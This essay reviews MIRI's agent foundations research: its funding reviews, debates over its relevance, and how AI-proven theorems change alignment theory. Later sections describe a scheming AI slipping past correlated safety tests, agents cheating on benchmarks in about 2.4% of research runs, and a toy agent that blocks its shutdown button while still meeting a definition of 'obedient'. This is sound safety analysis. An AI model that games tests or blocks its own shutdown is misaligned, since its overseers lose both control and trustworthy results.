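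The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years. They also doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. This objection looks stronger now than in 2016 because deep learning has become dominant.

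Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000. It wasn't confident in its verdict, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. If the research turned out to matter, few other funders were likely to have supported it.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence of a lack of progress. Suppose a reviewer is unimpressed by 95% of agendas with no real progress and 90% of agendas with real progress. Someone who starts out 50% sure that there was no progress should be only 51% sure after a poor review. A good review would be stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely if the progress is real. It should make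 them 67% sure that it is.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) gives two main reasons for a new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. The first was a very positive review of logical induction, received in 2017 from an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction when Open Philanthropy commissioned the outside reviews in 2016. The second was that Open Philanthropy had by then funded more groups in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. After weighing its advisers' arguments, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, but it was more convinced than before that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

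It is hard to know how much weight to give one enthusiastic reviewer. If 13 people independently judge work with no merit, and each has a 5% chance of liking it, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will. But this reviewer was unusually well qualified, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also written down what it would probably need to see to renew its support after two years. It wanted a stronger case for the research's relevance that was easier to evaluate, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". Writing this down was good practice, but almost any organisation can meet the last condition. The 2017 review didn't clearly show that MIRI had met either of the other two, since it assessed the quality of a result from the older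 agenda. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million over two years, and described the pros and cons much as before.

### Dewey's estimates

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that aims for a complete and principled account of how a system should reason and decide. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he put the chance that MIRI's theories would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%.

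Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff's theory of prediction with planning. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also thought that a finished theory might need too much computing power, or might describe reasoning in terms that don't fit a neural network.

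His other reason was that few AI researchers championed the work. He doubted that this was just because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style, since academics had taken an interest in other problems MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility. He did think something like that had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was good philosophy although few philosophers had taken it up. Given both reasons, he estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research.

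However, people were also going to do other research. Dewey was about 75% confident that some of it was more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Taking this research into account, Dewey lowered his estimate to 10%, which he considered the right number for deciding what to fund.

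He still wanted somebody to do the work, because few others would fund it and a 10% chance of significant help is worth something when the danger is a global catastrophe. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. He said his estimate would go up if people successfully applied such theories to existing AI systems, or if training on human reasoning ran into serious trouble.

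Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that small choices early in a design can make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. But he didn't think advanced AI would need bug-free code, or that most serious flaws would lead to catastrophe. He thought a careful team was more likely to get stuck, either because its system didn't work or because the system was obviously misaligned and nobody could fix it in time.

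Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent. Soares answered that MIRI had many kinds of failure in mind, but usually no simple match between a problem and a failure. For example, any system that reasons about the physical world has to cope with uncertainty about mathematics, so understanding that uncertainty should help in many ways at once. This is a reasonable answer for basic science, but it makes the link between problems and failures hard to test, because the research could succeed without preventing any particular failure.

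### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo suggested a deeper source of the disagreement. Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Biologists need the idea of fitness, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body and environment. Ngo thought good reasoning was more like fitness, but that many people around MIRI assumed it was like momentum, an assumption he called "realism about rationality".

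If he was right, a theorem about a perfect reasoner might not approximate anything. One system can be more intelligent than another without either approaching an ideal, just as one animal can be fitter than another without any animal being perfectly fit. Ngo later said that the real question was how much we can learn from the limit of very high intelligence about the systems people are worried about.

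Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, denied that the case for his research depended on this. He agreed that rationality was closer to fitness, but argued that the theory of evolution explains a great deal about animals even though fitness is messy, and that biologists would have been wrong not to want it. He also thought Ngo had misread logical induction, whose contribution was to replace a reasoner who knows every mathematical truth with one who has to work them out.

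Rohin Shah answered that biologists could build on natural selection and genetics because those theories make precise predictions. He couldn't think of much that anyone had achieved through a better general understanding of what makes particular animals fit. He said that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work does better to study animals that take them. He thought an imprecise theory can guide work directly on the thing it describes, but becomes unreliable when people build one layer of reasoning on top of another. Agent foundations depends on such layers, because it has to inform machine learning, which then has to inform the design of a future AI.

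Demski's answer seems enough to show that the research doesn't need an exact theory. But if the theory is loose, Shah's worry about its distance from a real AI becomes more serious.

Ngo has since moved towards MIRI's position. In the comments on his retrospective *What just happened?* (2026), he asks whether people before Newton or Darwin would also have called physics or life too complicated for a simple theory. He argues that a messy subject looks the same from the outside as one that nobody understands yet. This is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory of intelligence, but it isn't much evidence that one exists, since his examples are all fields where somebody found such a theory, and he concedes that other fields still have none.

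### What the research has to deliver

Supporters and critics of work on highly reliable agent designs often argued about different claims. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four arguments for the work.

| Argument | What the research has to deliver | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that helps with safety | It may speed up AI more than it helps |
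| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without equations | A loose theory may not reach real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build one aligned AI | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts what any AI will do | This is a much more demanding version of the same goal |

MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion, while critics such as Dewey mostly attacked the idea of an exact theory. However, Demski expected that people would one day be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, but John Wentworth told them it was his goal. Precise specification is a more modest goal than prediction because it requires only one AI that people understand. A commenter on Ngo's 2018 essay pointed out that engineers built aircraft that outperform birds without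 first fully understanding how birds fly.

Except for incidental utility, these arguments all say that the work should be the top priority. They also all assume that AI poses a serious risk and that safety research on ordinary machine learning won't be enough. Someone who is 80% sure that such research will be enough can be at most 20% sure of the case for making agent foundations the top priority, however good the theory is.

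Vanessa Kosoy proposed another way to rank the goals, in a comment on an earlier version of this map, *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020). She starts from how strong a guarantee people could get:

- *Plan A*: a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or very strong evidence that the algorithm meets the definition.
- *Plan B*: the same definition, a proof for an algorithm too slow to use, and informal reasons to think that a practical one is about as safe.
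- *Plan C*: exact models of every way that alignment can fail, and informal arguments that a given algorithm avoids them.

She thinks a sane civilisation would wait for Plan A, but in ours she would use the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. A researcher who falls back from Plan A to Plan B is following a ranking made in advance, and anyone can see what the change gives up. Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about MIRI's work, because each plan refers directly to the AI that people will build.

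### MIRI from 2018 to 2024

In its 2018 update, MIRI described its purpose as deconfusion and gave examples that weren't all mathematical. It also made its research private by default because it feared that publishing would help people build more powerful AI. This policy removed outside readers, who had been the best check on the work until then.

The next large project, the research push of 2020 and 2021, failed. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves, calls it the right bet but says it produced essentially nothing. The same employee calls the earlier agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because its ideas became basic to how people in the field discuss agency.

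By 2022 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, felt that their past alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction they wanted to pursue themselves. A colleague explained that they thought the work was producing results, but too slowly given how soon they expected powerful AI. Some of MIRI's researchers carried on with the old programmes. Then the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. According to a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), several former members had applied for joint funding to continue agent foundations elsewhere, but they got relatively little and still had no institution to replace MIRI.

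Much of this reflects how much time the experts think is left, though an outsider could easily mistake it for their judgment of the problems themselves. Suppose someone thinks a theory has a 40% chance of being useful if they finish it, and a 50% chance of being finished before powerful AI arrives. Its chance of helping is then 20%. If they come to expect AI much sooner and lower the chance of finishing in time to 5%, the chance of helping falls to 2%. They now have good reason to stop, even though their opinion of the theory hasn't changed.

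The failed project is evidence about one approach and the people who tried it. Because MIRI kept most of the details private, other researchers can't tell whether the problem or the plan was at fault. The evidence about the problems themselves comes mainly from the mathematics and is mixed. Logical induction gave a good answer to a question MIRI had posed, while the Löbian obstacle turned out to depend heavily on the use of formal proof.

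Kosoy thinks that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people wrongly concluded that every similar approach was doomed. She blames part of the failure on MIRI, which she says was something of an echo chamber, paid too little attention to earlier research and was badly organised. MIRI used to fund her and she has her own theoretical agenda, so she has an interest in separating MIRI's failure from the failure of the approach. The distinction is still sound, because a badly run organisation can fail at a problem that a better one would solve.

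One early contributor to agent foundations, whose result on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code led to a later paper, wrote under *What just happened?* that the field has little connection to the AI now under development. He calls it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and dislikes overselling it. Researchers can continue such work for its own sake, but they should then seek funding for it as mathematics rather than as risk reduction.

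### Why easy problems attract researchers

The drift towards easy problems that Wentworth describes in *The Field of AI Alignment* also makes it hard to know when to stop. The drift is partly due to selection, because people with nothing to show tend to leave. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 70% of the first group and 20% of the second leave. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one, so about 95% of those remaining work on the easy problem. As Wentworth acknowledges, this happens whether or not the easy problem is the right one to study.

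Wentworth also thinks individuals flinch from hard problems. In his example, Carol is studying ARC's guarded-diamond problem and realises that an AI able to tamper with the sensors can also corrupt the signals people would use to train it. She briefly wonders whether one could manage without trusting the sensors. She sees nowhere to start, so she returns to easier work and only afterwards finds reasons why it is useful. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with about as much technical knowledge as a physicist a few years past their doctorate, who are more likely to see where to start, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

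Several people objected, including Leo Gao, who pointed out that most work in any field is poor and that the most popular work isn't a reliable guide to what will succeed. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws that later shaped the industry. Wentworth replied that he cares whether a result will still be relevant once other parts of the problem are solved. By that standard, he thought interpretability might be on track if the field had about ten times longer than it seemed to have.

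Another commenter rejected Wentworth's view of ARC's problem and of debate. Both face worst-case objections, but the commenter didn't think anyone had proved that every workable combination of methods would fail to overcome them. On this view, Wentworth's Alice, who drops the ARC problem after a few months, may have given up too soon. An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth praised also objected, saying that blanket dismissals of mainstream work were unfair and made it harder to win support for theory.

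Another problem with the account of flinching is that any defence a researcher offers can count as a symptom, since Wentworth says that a person who is avoiding a hard problem will always find another justification. Some researchers surely behave like Carol, but the account gives outsiders no way to tell which ones. The argument about selection is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It also implies that funders will make the drift worse if they end support for all work that has produced no tangible results.

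### How a justification can stretch

Ngo criticizes work that produced plenty of results. In *What just happened?*, he uses "pragmatic alignment" to mean the habit of accepting almost any argument that a project would have good effects on AI safety. He worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and includes himself among those who went along with it.

Debate was one of several methods of supervision that Christiano and others proposed around 2018. Their practical work was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers described this as a first step towards the more ambitious methods. Ngo says that researchers largely never took the next step. RLHF helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

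Ngo also describes WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. Several researchers joined the project for safety reasons, because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Some people argued more generally that faster progress now would leave less room for a sudden and dangerous jump later. They applied this argument to investment, algorithms and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would keep progress slow. That assumption fails if enough people speed up the part they work on.

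Christiano has argued that RLHF mattered little for ChatGPT, and that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo responded with an OpenAI result in which people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than 100 times larger trained only on examples. Beth Barnes replied that the comparison probably overstates RLHF's advantage, because training had fitted the smaller model to the preferences of the people judging it. A commenter on the retrospective suggested a simpler explanation for the whole history, which is that capabilities may have been much easier to advance than alignment. In that case, a bad outcome doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

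Ngo's claims about motives are hard to check, but his account of RLHF shows an omission that people could have fixed at the time. Nobody seems to have said when the next step should be taken, or what they would conclude if it wasn't.

### Writing the conditions in advance

Ngo now recommends that people state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on and, if one turns out to be false, either admit it or explain that their reasons have changed. He wants them to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. A commenter warned that people can reinterpret principles as easily as forecasts, so the statements have to be specific.

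Together with the history of MIRI, this suggests a procedure for anyone starting on a toy problem:

1. Write the link in a sentence or two, and say whether the work should clarify a concept, expose an obstacle or yield a method.
2. Name one finding that would make you less confident in the link and one that would make you more confident, with a date for checking.
3. Keep a separate list of reasons to stop that have nothing to do with the problem, such as shorter forecasts, lost staff or a better use of the money.
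4. Choose a reviewer who doesn't depend on the project for pay or reputation. Ask separately about progress and relevance, and record beforehand what you expect the reviewer to say if the work is good and if it isn't.
5. If you stop, publish what you tried and which of these conditions ended it.

The recorded forecasts would have shown the problem with the 2016 review before anyone carried it out, because MIRI expected much the same reaction in either case. A better test would have given fewer reviewers much more time, or asked for something other than an opinion. Following Dewey's idea, MIRI might have predicted that by 2021 somebody outside the organisation would use one of its results to explain or fix a fault in an ordinary AI system. If nobody had, that would have counted against the claim that its theories apply to real systems, but not against the claim that they clarify concepts.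 To test the second claim, a reviewer could have looked for arguments that people could now settle but couldn't before.

A date can also cut off good work. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a commenter noted that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a result, and another replied that funders have no good way to recognise such a person in the meantime. The date should therefore trigger a review rather than end the work automatically. If the review is inconclusive, a sensible default is to follow Dewey's advice on MIRI, which was to sustain the work at its current size without funding growth.

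Restating the problem is often the right response to a bad review, but it is also the easiest way to avoid a bad review. Restatements are most reassuring when they restore a missing difficulty. Debate theorists did this when they limited the honest debater's computing power, which made their theorem harder to prove and more relevant to the risk. When a restatement removes a difficulty, somebody should be able to say who is now responsible for it. ARC set aside the case of an AI that fools its catastrophe detector, but said so and had a separate plan for that case. If nobody is working on the removed difficulty, a group can solve its new problem completely without reducing the risk.

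The timing of the change also matters. If a group announces a new purpose only after it has results, rather than when it could still fail, it has usually chosen one that those results already serve. To test for this, an outside reviewer can describe the danger and several candidate problems, including the restated one, to a competent researcher who doesn't know what the group has solved, and ask which problem they would choose. If the researcher chooses a different one and the group can't explain the difference, it has probably retreated to a problem it knows how to solve.

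## What changes when AI systems solve the formal problems

A group that retreated to problems it knew how to solve used to be limited by how many of them it could solve. AI systems removed much of that limit in 2026.

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It says that if such a rule never flattens space at any point (technically, if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero), then another rule of the same kind undoes it. Fable's counterexample sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

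((1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but a reader can check by hand that the rule sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. People did little of the work. *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (Smithsonian magazine, 2026) reports that another mathematician suggested the problem, Fable worked on it during the World Cup final, and several mathematicians then verified the answer.

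In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture related to a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), the model worked autonomously and mathematicians checked the proof afterwards.

Proofs have also become cheap. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and it published versions for the proof checker Lean. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Lean matters because models also write convincing proofs that are wrong. In February, OpenAI (2026) changed its mind about whether one of its solutions to First Proof, a set of research problems, was correct after experts examined it. But the blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics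 Problems* that a Lean proof doesn't show that a theorem means what people say it means.

When a proof took a year, people had a strong reason to ask first whether the result was worth proving, and colleagues had time to object. An easy proof was also a warning that the definitions had left out the hard part. That warning is much weaker when a model can prove difficult statements overnight. Anthropic (2026) reports that the mathematicians who set the First Proof problems argue that most modern research consists of working out what the question is.

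### A conjecture about shared concepts

AI systems have also solved a problem that alignment researchers posed. John Wentworth and David Lorell want to know when two minds that learn about the same world must form matching concepts. The answer might help people find a concept such as "diamond" inside an AI that models the world very differently.

Their main tool is the *natural latent*. The temperature of a room with two thermometers is an example. It explains why the two readings agree, and either reading is enough to work it out, so two observers who each see only one thermometer can both find the temperature.

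The definition has two versions. In the deterministic version, either reading must almost completely determine the latent's value. In the stochastic version, once you know one reading, the other must add almost no information about the latent. A latent that combines the temperature with a hidden coin flip, such as "21 degrees, heads", meets the stochastic version but not the deterministic one, because neither thermometer carries any information about the coin. In this case, dropping the coin gives a latent that meets the deterministic version too. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with errors at most a constant factor larger.

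*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in August 2025, four months after the same team offered a $500 bounty on the problem. The team expected the result to be foundational for nearly all its later work on natural latents. Then Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* included a guess that an automated prover might prove the conjecture in a year or two. Seven months later, Lorell had a proof in Lean after working with language models for about a month.

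The constant in this proof is 1,771, compared with 9 in the invalid proof. If a stochastic latent's errors add up to 0.001 bits, the invalid proof would have guaranteed a deterministic latent with errors of at most 0.009 bits. The new proof guarantees only a limit of 1.77 bits, which is more than the information in a coin flip and so isn't useful for simple cases. Other people soon used models to reduce the constant to 698 and then to 96. Numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2.

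Wentworth and Lorell can now move from the stochastic definition to the deterministic one without worrying that the conjecture is false. But they also wanted to understand why it holds, and Lorell hadn't closely studied how the proof worked when he published it. One researcher who helped extend the result said he didn't think it was particularly important for the wider agenda. The proof doesn't show whether the concepts inside a real AI are natural latents at all, and the link depends on this.

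The same researcher used GPT-5.6 to prove a version for any number of observations. He read the formal definitions and was happy with them, and Lean correctly checked the proof. Then he noticed that the theorem was weaker than the one he wanted. The latent only had to be recoverable from all the observations except one, when he had meant any single observation. With two thermometers these requirements are the same, but with ten, an observer gets nine readings under the first and only one under the second.

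### Resolution's two filters

Resolution, the organisation Irving co-founded, sees easy-to-produce proofs as an opportunity for theory. It began in 2026 as Sequent, with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since given it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

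In his 80,000 Hours interview, Irving argues that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because models are best at tasks where a computer can check the answer. People would choose the definitions, and models would prove conjectures, look for counterexamples and run numerical tests.

One toy problem Irving would like to see is based on a loop in which AI companies train a model, have it generate more data, train on that data, and repeat. He wants the simplest mathematical version of this loop that still produces effects seen in real models. One such effect is *subliminal learning*, in which a model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to like owls too. If the toy version didn't reproduce this, people would know before proving anything about it that it had left out something important.

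Resolution plans to use theory and experiment as two filters on the ideas its AI researchers produce. Suppose they produce 1,000 ideas, ten of them good, and each filter passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. One filter leaves 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones. Two independent filters leave about 8 good ideas and 10 bad ones. But if the theorem and the experiment leave out the same danger, all 99 bad ideas that passed the first filter may also pass the second.

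Resolution says that "our theories and proofs will be toy", so an experiment could still add confidence even after a formal proof. It aims to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It also acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

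Its budget shows how scarce that judgement could become. At $2,000 per proof, the $108 million that comes without conditions would pay for 54,000 proofs. If 60 people each took a working day to decide whether one theorem mattered, they would need more than three years to judge them all.

### Why mistakes of relevance are harder to catch

Irving and Jacob Pfau, another founder of Resolution, have described how this could go wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), they and their coauthors argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that the next AI is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

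They distinguish *crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, from *fuzzy* ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as success. The worst are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their main examples is deciding what a result on a stand-in problem implies about a dangerous AI.

Lean can catch a wrong step in a proof, but it can't detect that a theorem is about the wrong thing. Later theorems built on that theorem won't contradict it, so more mathematics may only make the mistake look better established. Aviation had a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. It took researchers from outside engineering to find what the specification left out.

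Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why such mistakes may be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

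Papers by copies of one AI are also likely to share assumptions. Suppose a scheming AI has an even chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and the AI passes every test if the assumption is false. Then it passes all ten at least 10% of the time, about 100 times as often.

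Scientists usually find such errors when something they built on them fails. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* uses the term *unsafe to verify* for tasks where people can't safely wait for such a failure. According to Irving, a company will notice and fix a training method that produces a weak model, but it may not get a second try if the method produces a capable model with the goal of taking over.

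One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people will trust AI research less. They might treat a million AI-written papers as worth a few thousand human ones, which would waste a lot of effort but wouldn't make anyone overconfident. That is plausible as long as people remain suspicious. It would be harder to stay suspicious of a theorem that Lean has checked, even though the check doesn't show that the theorem is relevant.

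There is also evidence that automated research works when people set the target. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as flattery and deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. About 2.4% of the 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as building training data to imitate the benchmark.

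Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. But people had chosen and validated the benchmarks, and when the agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. This suggests that people may contribute most by choosing what to measure. The study doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, since it cites them to explain why these tasks are comparatively safe to automate.

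### A correct theorem about an obedient agent

A checked theorem can fail to cover the danger, as in the earlier example of an agent that can block its shutdown button. The agent first either waits or blocks the button, then either works or switches off.

An agent is *obedient* if it switches off in every run in which someone presses the button. Suppose an agent makes its first choice by expected payoff, then follows a fixed rule to switch off after a press and otherwise work. It is a theorem that this agent is obedient, whatever the chance of a press and however much blocking reduces its payoff. The proof takes one line, because the rule requires the agent to switch off after a press, and Lean would accept it.

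But with the payoffs in the earlier example, this agent blocks the button because it does better that way. Nobody can then press the button, and the agent is obedient because it is never in a situation where it would have to obey.

A reviewer who reads only the proof will find nothing wrong. A careful reviewer would notice that the theorem covers only runs in which someone presses the button, ask what could prevent a press, and find blocking listed among the agent's actions in the definitions. The surest way to find the flaw is to set the proof aside and test the definition of obedience on an agent that everyone agrees is bad. Under that definition, an agent that blocks the button, and would ignore a press anyway, still counts as obedient.

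### Can AI systems judge relevance?

A computer could have found that bad agent. The model allows only eight agents, since there are two first moves, two responses to a press and two responses to no press. Six of the eight are obedient, and four of those six block the button. In a larger model, an AI could search for the most harmful agent that still meets the definition of safety, and anyone could then check what it found.

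Models can already do this kind of work in mathematics. The researcher who extended Lorell's proof wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent explains the connection between two observations at least as well as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample with two coins that usually land the same way and a latent that reveals the first coin 1% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. This latent explains 1% of the connection and has 1% of the error that comes from always revealing the coin. A deterministic latent can't reveal the coin only occasionally, so to explain at least as much it must have at least the full error, which is 100 times as large. Replacing 1% with a smaller number makes this ratio as large as you like. The researcher agreed that his version was false and began looking for a weaker one.

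This kind of search covers only what the model contains. If someone repairs the definition of obedience by also requiring the agent to leave the chance of a press unchanged, all four blockers fail. But the model treats a press as a random event, so it can't represent an agent that hides the evidence that would make people press the button. Finding that omission requires knowledge of the world outside the model.

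Language models have some of that knowledge, and a little evidence suggests they can use it to criticise research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) compares how human experts and AI agents reviewed research that AI agents had carried out. In a project on AI personas, both kinds of reviewer objected that the personality traits looked hand-picked, and one review called them "the friendliest possible case". This criticism is about relevance and doesn't depend on finding a mistake in the analysis.

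AI systems can therefore help people reject a link more easily than trust one. People can check a counterexample that an AI finds, but if it finds none, it may only have looked in the wrong places. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide errors in a body of research while another tries to find them. The same exercise would work for toy problems. Suppose an AI finds 18 of 20 omissions that people planted in formal models, and never reports one that isn't there. If you thought a new model had a 50% chance of a serious omission and the AI finds none, your estimate should fall to about 9%. But this assumes that any omission in the new model is as easy to find as the planted ones, and people can plant only the kinds of omission they already know about.
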